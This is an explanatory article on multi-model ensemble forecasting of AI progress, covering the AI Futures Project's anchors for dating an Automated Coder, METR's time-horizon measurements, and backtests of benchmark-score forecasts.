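# Multi-model ensemble forecasts of AI capabilities and their effects

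## What an ensemble of forecasting models is

An ensemble of forecasting models is a set of models that forecast the same quantity and whose results a forecaster considers together. Climate scientists have used ensembles for decades, and economists have long averaged competing forecasts. Forecasters of artificial intelligence now use ensembles for questions such as when AI will take over the programming at a leading laboratory, how high the best system will score on a test next year, or how much AI will add to economic growth. Any single model of AI progress depends on choices that its builder could reasonably have made differently. Comparing it with other models gives forecasters some idea of how much those choices matter, but how good an idea depends on how different the models really are.

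### One date, three methods

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an ensemble of three forecasting methods in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The first method extrapolates the length of programming task that AI can complete, and the second extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The third extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer, because revenue has so far risen with capability.

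The speed-up method is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every *T* months, the wait until AC is

*T* × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of five months. Reaching AC would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts it in spring 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would put it in late 2027.

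Each of the three methods is a *member* of the ensemble. The *spread* is how far apart the members' forecasts are. It was small in August, when the methods gave quite similar dates, which surprised the authors. The date is an *aggregate outcome*, meaning a single summary result. The *trajectory* is the path to that outcome, including the order and speed of events. Uplift might climb steadily to 20 by spring 2028, or it might stay near 3 through 2027 and then rise to 20 within months. Both paths reach 20 on the same date, but they give companies and governments very different amounts of warning.

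A *shared assumption* is a dataset, equation, parameter or judgement that several members rely on, so that an error in it affects them all. The August forecast has a few. All three methods use one larger model, which projects computing power and research labour and estimates capability from them. Brendan Halstead noted that its input series were rough and dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more spending on AI hardware. If the series are too low, all three dates come out too late, but the spread between them stays just as small. The same three people also chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but say they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Kokotajlo took the agreement between the methods as some reason for more confidence. That seems fair, since revenue and engineers' speed are different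 kinds of evidence, but three methods inside one model justify much less confidence than three independent ones would.

The group's next forecast had a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used six methods to date a later milestone, the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. The methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest source was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Several of the six methods use either METR's estimates or Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check an estimate on which much of the ensemble depends.

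### Four things that people call ensembles

A forecast can go wrong because its parameters have the wrong values (parameter uncertainty), because the model has the wrong form (structural uncertainty), or because someone misjudged what the evidence means (judgemental uncertainty). Forecasters use the word "ensemble" for four arrangements, and each is good at revealing a different part of this uncertainty.

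**Separately built models** are the best guide to structural uncertainty, since data often cannot settle the form of a model. METR, for example, fits an exponential curve to the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The early part of a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, looks much the same, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that if a logistic curve were fitted instead, tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) objects to picking one theory among several that fit the data, for instance because it is the simplest, and prefers to report the range of predictions that the data and credible assumptions allow. Separately built models are a practical way to explore that range, though they leave out any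 form that nobody has thought to build. If each team runs its model only once, with its best guesses, the ensemble also doesn't show parameter uncertainty.

**One model run with many parameter values** has the opposite strengths. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits a straight line to the scores of the best models on its index of general capability. It then refits the line on 500 resampled versions of the data, which gives 500 slightly different slopes and starting points. It uses these and the scatter of models around the line to compute a band that should contain the next leading model's score nine times out of ten. For early December 2026, the line is at 168.8 and the band runs from 165.2 to 175.0.

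All 500 refits are straight lines, so the band doesn't account for changes in the trend's slope. The slope has already changed once, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Leading scores rose by about 6 points a year before then and by about 14 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in mid-December 2024, scored 142.7, while the upper limit of the band around the older trend was 139.2 that week.

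**A crowd of human judges**, such as an expert survey or a prediction market, brings in considerations that no equation contains. It also exposes differences of judgement that a single modeller would never notice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Their answers rarely show why. Two people who name different years may disagree about a growth rate or about the whole mechanism. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the definition held fixed, changing the framing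 moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

**A panel of language models** replaces the human judges with AI systems. In an analysis of OpenAI's Codex software, Epoch AI had three leading models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to the code without AI tools. Those estimates were about past work, but forecasters can use the same method to make predictions. A panel is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and disagreement among the models gives some sense of how much the answer depends on which model is used. It does not reveal errors that all the models learned from similar training text.

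Real forecasts often mix these arrangements. The August forecast of the AC date combines three methods and many simulated runs with different parameter values. It also combines the views of three authors, who each chose their own parameters and then adjusted the output by hand. A wide range of dates could come from any of these sources, so it helps to know which one produced it.

### From airline passengers to AI

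Researchers usually trace the modern practice of combining forecasts to *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. They combined two existing sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that a weighted combination could have a smaller average squared error than either set alone. Combining helps because two forecasts seldom have exactly the same errors, so some of the errors cancel. Bates and Granger based the weights on each forecast's past errors, and economists have argued about how best to choose weights ever since.

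Climate scientists added organised comparison through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Projects, in which teams around the world run their own climate models on the same prescribed path of greenhouse gas concentrations. Differences in the output therefore come from the models rather than from each team's emissions assumptions. One figure in the fifth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on 42 such projections. Researchers commonly take a plain average, "one vote per model", and use the range or standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) sets out two familiar objections to this equal weighting. Some models match the observations better than others and should count for more, and models that share methods are partly copies of one another, so each should have less weight.

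How well anyone can choose weights depends on how many observations there are to check them against, which Cressie and colleagues show varies widely between fields. Weather forecasters have plenty. Climate modellers have some decades of past temperatures, which help but do not guarantee accuracy later. Nine teams in one comparison estimated the natural exchange of carbon dioxide between land, ocean and air, for which there are almost no direct measurements, so the statistician can rely only on how closely the teams' estimates agree.

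AI forecasts fall at various points on that scale. Forecasters can check a predicted test score within months, but they can't check a predicted AC date until AC arrives. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against, and they want its influential models scrutinised as climate models are. They also trace much of the apparent disagreement to different definitions, a problem that climate modellers reduce by agreeing on the quantities and inputs beforehand.

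The AI Futures Project used a single model before it adopted an ensemble. The first version forecast the date of AC from task lengths alone. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group added the uplift and revenue methods in August, largely because nobody knew what task length corresponds to AC, or whether any finite length does.

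### The measures on which AI forecasts rest

A *benchmark score* is usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right. Forecasters like to use it because it is easy to check, but it cannot rise above 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that test questions have leaked into training data.

The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time *t*, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. In symbols, the curve is

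P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

and the 50% time horizon is the *t* at which a = b log t.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon cannot necessarily work alone for two hours, or complete half of every kind of two-hour job. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time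 changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasts made now are also limited by METR's test tasks. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate on its own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that forecasts built on the benchmark time horizon greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. At the least, time horizons on test tasks and on office work are different quantities, and an ensemble should not mix them.

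*Coding uplift* is closer to what automation forecasters want to know, but harder to measure. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Faster work also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

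*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute. To measure capability, the AI Futures Project now uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. As with temperatures in Celsius, the differences between scores are meaningful but the ratios are not. Lifland and colleagues assume that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, which lets them convert one to the other. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI.

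Forecasters may soon have another data series, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI had released its own the month before.

### The steps of the job

1. Gather members that forecast the quantity in question, ideally from people who worked apart and used different evidence.
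2. Make them comparable, with the same milestone, the same units and the same conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates, for instance, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.
3. Combine them, either in a *mixture*, which averages the members' probabilities, or by *quantile averaging*, which averages their medians, their 10th percentiles and so on.
4. Test for dependence: measure the spread, look for shared assumptions, and estimate the *effective number of models*, which is how many fully independent models would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand.
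5. Interpret the result, including how much the agreement is worth and which trajectories remain open.
6. Score the forecasts once the answers are in. Where the answers are years away, a *backtest* can stand in: fit the method to earlier data and score it on later data that it has not seen.

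## Dating a capability milestone by several methods

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some models estimated how much computation such an AI would need. Others used an outside view, which ignores technical details and relies on evidence such as how often ambitious research programmes have succeeded in the past. The review also included judgement-based forecasts. Epoch's staff rated the forecasts and weighted them accordingly. The medians ranged from the 2040s, for some of the judgement-based forecasts, to after 2100, for the outside-view model that the staff rated highest. When forecasts differ this much, a combined date depends mostly on the weights, and nobody could check the weights because none of the forecast dates had arrived.

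The computation-based models have had the most influence on later work. They estimate how much computation the milestone requires and then project when a developer will have that much. For decades, forecasters based the estimate on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts how the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations that a brain performs per second. In 1988 he used this comparison to forecast artificial general intelligence in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a brain rather than to run one, counted better algorithms as extra computation, and reached a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's model also accounted for AI speeding up AI research and gave a date of 2040. With updated inputs, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early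 2030s, because computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected.

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model keeps the projection but estimates the required computation from trends in what AI can already do, instead of from the brain. It includes no outside-view method, and human judgement enters through the parameters and final corrections.

Better evidence about capabilities did not settle the date. The model behind *AI 2027*, when run with median parameters, had put the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than AC, in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 successor put it in 2032. Most of the difference came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research. These modelling changes moved the forecasters' views more than the new data did, which was a good reason to use more than one method.

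### One requirement, three estimates

In each AI Futures Model simulation, AC arrives when effective compute passes the level AC requires. Nobody knows that level, so the forecasters estimate it with an *anchor*, a measurable trend they extend until it reaches a value they associate with AC. The three members of the August ensemble differ only in their anchors.

An invented example shows how an anchor becomes a date. In August the model started from an ECI of 161, rising by 15 points a year. Suppose one anchor put AC at an ECI of 185 and another put it at 200. At a constant rate of progress, AC would be 19 months away by the first anchor and 31 months by the second. If AI speeds up research along the way, both dates come sooner and the gap between them shrinks. The members' dates can therefore be close partly because they all share this acceleration.

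### Task length

To use the time horizon, the forecasters match the horizons of past systems with the effective compute available when those systems came out, fit a trend, and extend it to the horizon they think AC needs. The AI Futures Project revised both inputs in April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his co-author Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR updated its test and newer models stayed on the fast trend.

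Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) needs, measured at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. If the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, dividing the requirement by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, AC arrives a little over six months earlier. He made the change because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That is thin evidence for a change of this size, but it is hard to say what better evidence would look like before an AC exists.

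The shape of the trend matters even more. If AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, so the forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each doubling takes only 2% less time, they take 200 months, or almost 17 years. The two curves would look nearly the same over the few doublings measured so far.

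METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter for this effect could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049. It argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely, and that rough estimates of a more direct measure, such as uplift, would give a narrower range. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Because it was built separately, it would be a more independent member of the ensemble than a fourth anchor. However, it predicts when 99% of AI research and development will be automated, so a forecaster would have to convert its date before comparing it with a date for AC.

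The measured trend may also not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, at 80% success, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's data implied. If the horizon were shorter on real work but grew at the same rate, AC would be delayed by a fixed number of doublings. Slower growth is a bigger problem for the forecast, because every remaining doubling takes longer. Four months of data from one company can't establish the slower rate, but they make the time-horizon anchor look less secure than its long record on test tasks suggests.

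A smaller problem came from the model's code. To link time horizons with effective compute, the earlier version used the rate at which effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. This was harmless while AI gave researchers little help, but once AI was contributing, it understated how much effective compute had gone into each doubling of the time horizon. The model then applied that relationship to a projection that did include AI's help, so its forecast date for AC was too early. The August version corrects this.

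### Coding uplift

The uplift anchor works through a part of the model that estimates how much coding a company gets from its engineers and AI agents together at each level of capability. That estimate depends on the uplift today, the distribution of coding tasks by difficulty (which determines whether AI takes them over gradually or nearly all at once), and the capability at which AI can do all of them, which is AC. The time-horizon and revenue anchors give the AC level directly. With the uplift anchor, the forecasters instead enter how fast uplift is growing today, and the model calculates the AC level consistent with that growth.

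In this model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off slightly above 100%. A share above 100% makes no sense, but the higher ceiling lets the curve reach 100% at a finite level of capability. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, humans would still be better at some important task however capable AI became, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

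The simple version of the method extrapolates only uplift minus 1. The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's medians, starting in mid-August 2026, and each later row changes one input.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | Months | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
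| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift at AC makes the least difference. The full model implies a median of 32x, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20x because the model does not account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than humans would. Going back to 32x delays the forecast date of AC by only three and a half months. The doubling time and the present uplift matter much more, and unlike the uplift at AC, they could be measured now.

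The doubling time of uplift minus 1 is hard to measure well. The estimate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or about one doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues thought this too fast, because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They instead dated the model to when the trend would have reached its level, which stretched the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is longer, at five months, because he partly deferred to Lifland and to another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose sense was that uplift was growing more slowly.

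The two surveys also measured slightly different things. The first found a median uplift of 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second found a geometric mean of 4x. That difference could explain part of the rise, although it would be surprising if it explained most of it.

Constant exaggeration by the staff does limited damage to the forecast. If people always report twice the true value of uplift minus 1, the estimated doubling time is still right, and AC needs one extra doubling, which takes five months on Kokotajlo's figures. Exaggeration that grows as the tools become more impressive would make the estimated doubling time too short, and the forecast does not correct for this.

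Data on merged code, which don't rely on people's impressions of their own speed, suggest that 2x was, if anything, low. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) used several economic models to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Every model gave an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone. Under Cobb-Douglas, a standard production function, a researcher who used to spend half the working day on code gets 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much done. The weak point is the assumption about the value of a line, since AI may write longer code for the same job. But these estimates are for research as a whole, and the uplift on coding itself should be higher.

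The present level is also rising quickly. Anthropic staff reported 12x productivity in the autumn, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. That figure is self-reported and covers all their work, so it can't directly replace the 2x in the table, but even a heavily discounted version would shorten the estimated time to the milestone.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a more basic objection. A tool can multiply a programmer's output by any number and still produce nothing without a programmer, so the reader argued that evidence of AI working on its own should count for much more than evidence that it speeds people up. The reply was that AI is taking over the work in a continuous transition, so how much it speeds people up is a fair proxy for how much is left to automate.

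If AI did part of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, a 20x uplift would mean that AI did 95% of the work. Whether a company would then give up its engineers depends on the other 5%. If those tasks are a little harder than the rest, AC follows soon afterwards, but if they include deciding what to build and noticing when the AI has gone wrong, the best programmers could reach an uplift far above 32x while the company still needed them. The same reader later suggested that the error could also go the other way, because managers might ask AI for software directly well before programmers reach 32x. The objection widens the range of plausible dates in both directions for both the simple extrapolation and the full model.

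### Revenue

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had already included a crude forecast based on revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would pass $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight in their overall views, but noted that every earlier technology boom had levelled off and that nobody knew what level of revenue would indicate general intelligence.

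The August anchor is more careful. It relates the leading model developer's annualised revenue to ECI rather than to the date, so a slowdown in data centre construction or an acceleration from AI research affects the forecast. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend this exponential trend, guess the leading developer's revenue when it reaches AC, and read off the corresponding ECI.

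That guess matters much more here than the equivalent guess does for uplift. At 15 points a year, a forecaster who thinks AC corresponds to ten times as much revenue gets a date a year later. The date also depends on how fast revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project expected growth to slow and used a median current growth rate of five to seven times a year. If, for illustration, revenue had to rise a hundredfold before AC, that would take two years at tenfold growth and about two years and seven months at sixfold growth.

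A company can also raise its revenue without improving its AI, by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers or by charging them a higher margin. The forecasters acknowledge this, and that revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI even if the compute share and margin stayed fixed. They tried to allow for all this when choosing parameters.

One reader of the forecast argued that some 2026 revenue came from trial projects at large companies and from computing deals that suppliers had financed, and that it could keep growing while capability stood still. Another noted that competition between similar models could hold revenue down while capability rose. The first problem makes AC look too close, and the second makes it look too far off. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Revenue is probably the least reliable of the three anchors on its own,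 but it is still useful because customers' spending is not subject to the errors in METR's task set or in staff surveys.

### Weights and corrections by hand

Each forecaster chose a weight for each anchor, and the model combined the results as a weighted mixture. Uplift got the most weight. A reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page gave his weight for uplift as 49.9%, which leaves about half for time horizon and revenue together. The AI Futures Project favours uplift because the value that corresponds to AC is clearer than for the other two, and because uplift minus 1 follows a more nearly exponential path than time horizon does as effective compute grows. Time horizon, however, is easier to measure than uplift and is a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't based on the methods' past accuracy. Bates and Granger could weight airline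 forecasts by past errors, but no such errors exist for AC.

For Kokotajlo, the uplift anchor alone gave a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple extrapolation. The gap is probably because the full model lets AI speed up the growth of effective compute and lets the doubling time shrink as AC approaches.

The forecasters then adjusted the model's output for whatever they thought it had missed. Their final dates for AC were as follows.

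| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo changed his forecast very little. He narrowed his range slightly because the anchors agreed, and moved his date for AC one month earlier after comparing events so far with the *AI 2027* scenario.

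Lifland moved his forecast for AC later, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, choosing a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model's output was December 2028, and he later judged that his own date looked better. In December 2025 this kind of correction moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032. By August he thought the newer model needed less correction than the *AI 2027* model had, because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

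He also worried about training data. The model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. If AI companies run short of good data and cannot fully rely on AI-generated text and tasks, progress will be slower than the model projects.

Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Some considerations pointed to an earlier date, such as an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research that found Claude Opus 5 about equal to human experts at choosing promising research directions on tasks with checkable answers. But he suspected that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit how much a company could hand over to it. He also expected unknown problems to cause delay on balance.

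The medians in the table are more than two years apart, even though all three people used the same model and anchors, because they chose different parameters and corrections. One person's result alone therefore gives a poor idea of the uncertainty. The corrections mostly guarded against AC coming later than the model projected, but the next large surprise was in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That pace had a probability of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's August simulations.

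## Forecasting benchmark scores and task lengths with competing models

New results arrive often, so forecasters can fit several statistical models to the same past benchmark scores or time horizons and test each model on later AI systems. They can then choose the best model or keep all those that perform about equally well. In practice, this choice is difficult because the record is short and includes few leading systems.

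### Six routes to a benchmark score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the score of the best available AI system. Each starts from either a system's release date or the logarithm of its training computation.

Two of the routes go directly from the input *x* to the score *y*, which lies between 0 and 1. They use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

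y = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u).

The other four routes go through an intermediate measure of general ability, *z*. Each uses a straight line from the input to ability, z = cx + d, and then a sigmoid from ability to score, y = σ(ez + f). One measure is PC-1, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between systems. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two systems' answers they prefer. Two inputs and three ways of reaching the score (directly, through PC-1 or through Elo) make six routes.

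The straight line is fitted only to frontier systems, which for the release-date routes are those that no earlier system had outperformed. The sigmoid from ability to score is fitted to every system, on the assumption that ability and score are related in the same way for weak and strong systems. An indirect route can therefore use more data than a direct one.

For the backtest on six benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 systems by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the fitting data and repeated this for the remaining groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier systems, so 0.082 means about 8 percentage points.

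| Way of reaching the score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best route went from release date through PC-1, and the worst went from computation through Elo. It is unclear why the worst did so badly, because computation worked reasonably well with PC-1 and Elo worked well with release date. A few badly predicted systems might explain it, since each test group contained few frontier systems and some test periods lasted only two months. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance.

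Release date predicted scores poorly when Pimpale and colleagues included all systems, not just frontier ones. Its error was 0.146, compared with 0.068 for PC-1. A small, cheap system can come out on the same day as a leading one. Among frontier systems, the date reflects both growing computation and better algorithms, which probably explains why it predicted their scores well.

Pimpale and colleagues made their actual forecasts with the route from release date through Elo, which had come second in the backtest. They chose it because almost all leading systems had Elo ratings, while most of their developers no longer published training computation. Their main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They predicted that the best score in January 2026 would be 87% if developers built good tools and prompts around their systems, and 54% with a simple setup. The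 choice of data mattered more than the choice of route, because this 33-point gap is much larger than the differences between most of the routes' errors.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. This may be because the sigmoid levelled off at 100%, although 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems are probably flawed. A lower ceiling would have given a lower forecast. But Epoch AI doubts that flaws held scores down to about 80%, since the many systems it ran had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

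The other two forecasts were too low. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the forecast was 66% even with good tools, and the result was 82%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and where 1 is the level of human experts, the forecast was 0.73 and the result was 1.13, though that result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026. It came earlier, but within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

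The forecasters had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because nearly all their data predated reasoning models. Averaging the six routes would not have removed this problem, because they all used data from the same older systems and ended in a sigmoid.

### Many time horizons from one set of tasks

Forecasting time horizons requires fitting a curve to each AI system's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, then fitting a trend to the horizons by release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used a logistic curve for each system and an exponential trend, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other statisticians have since tried alternatives to both.

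In March 2026 Alexander Barry, a statistician working for METR, tried eleven alternatives to the logistic curve. One gave every AI system the same slope, and another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, since even people sometimes fail at trivial tasks. Several, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assumed no formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, reasonable methods gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% time horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. Estimates for older systems generally changed less, because METR had plenty of tasks that were too hard for them.

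Barry also showed that the original method can shorten a system's 50% horizon when the system does better. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 80% sooner but to 50% later. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which reversed both effects.

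Barry compared the methods' predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curves and predicting the missing results. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both of his measures. With only about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information.

The October re-analysis by Fithian and Drew Nguyen supports this. They scored the methods in 12 ways on task families left out of the fit, and the common slope beat METR's original method on 11 of them. Two new models beat the common slope on all 12. One allows difficulty to rise unevenly with human time, but in the same way for every AI system. The other also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but he fitted them separately to each system,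 and they did not beat the simpler method.

Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the new and old curves are nearly the same. The re-analysis does not challenge the exponential trend or provide a new doubling time, so it improves the record of past progress more than it changes forecasts.

It also shows that running the same tests more often would not help much, because further attempts at a task mostly repeat the earlier results. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR would learn more from adding tasks.

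The choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty in Barry's analysis, often a factor of 2 in either direction. Without METR's public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, mainly because the system had done very well on a few RE-Bench problems. Barry also estimated that correcting errors in the human times would lower the horizon by 25 to 40% under the original method, but he was very unsure of this.

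Estimates at 80% success depend even more on the model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and estimates the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. For the newest system in the data, the estimate is about 5 minutes, while METR's is 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had instead given about twice METR's figures for recent systems. The results probably differ because Moss treated researchers' guesses of task length like timed human attempts, which made difficulty look more variable. This uncertainty also affects forecasts that state the requirement for a milestone at 80% success, as the AI Futures Project's do.

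### How much the doubling time moves

METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. The change lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, so the trend became steeper.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
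| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 barely differ because METR did not re-test the oldest systems and used their old results in both columns. For the later periods, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, but the choice of starting year made a bigger difference.

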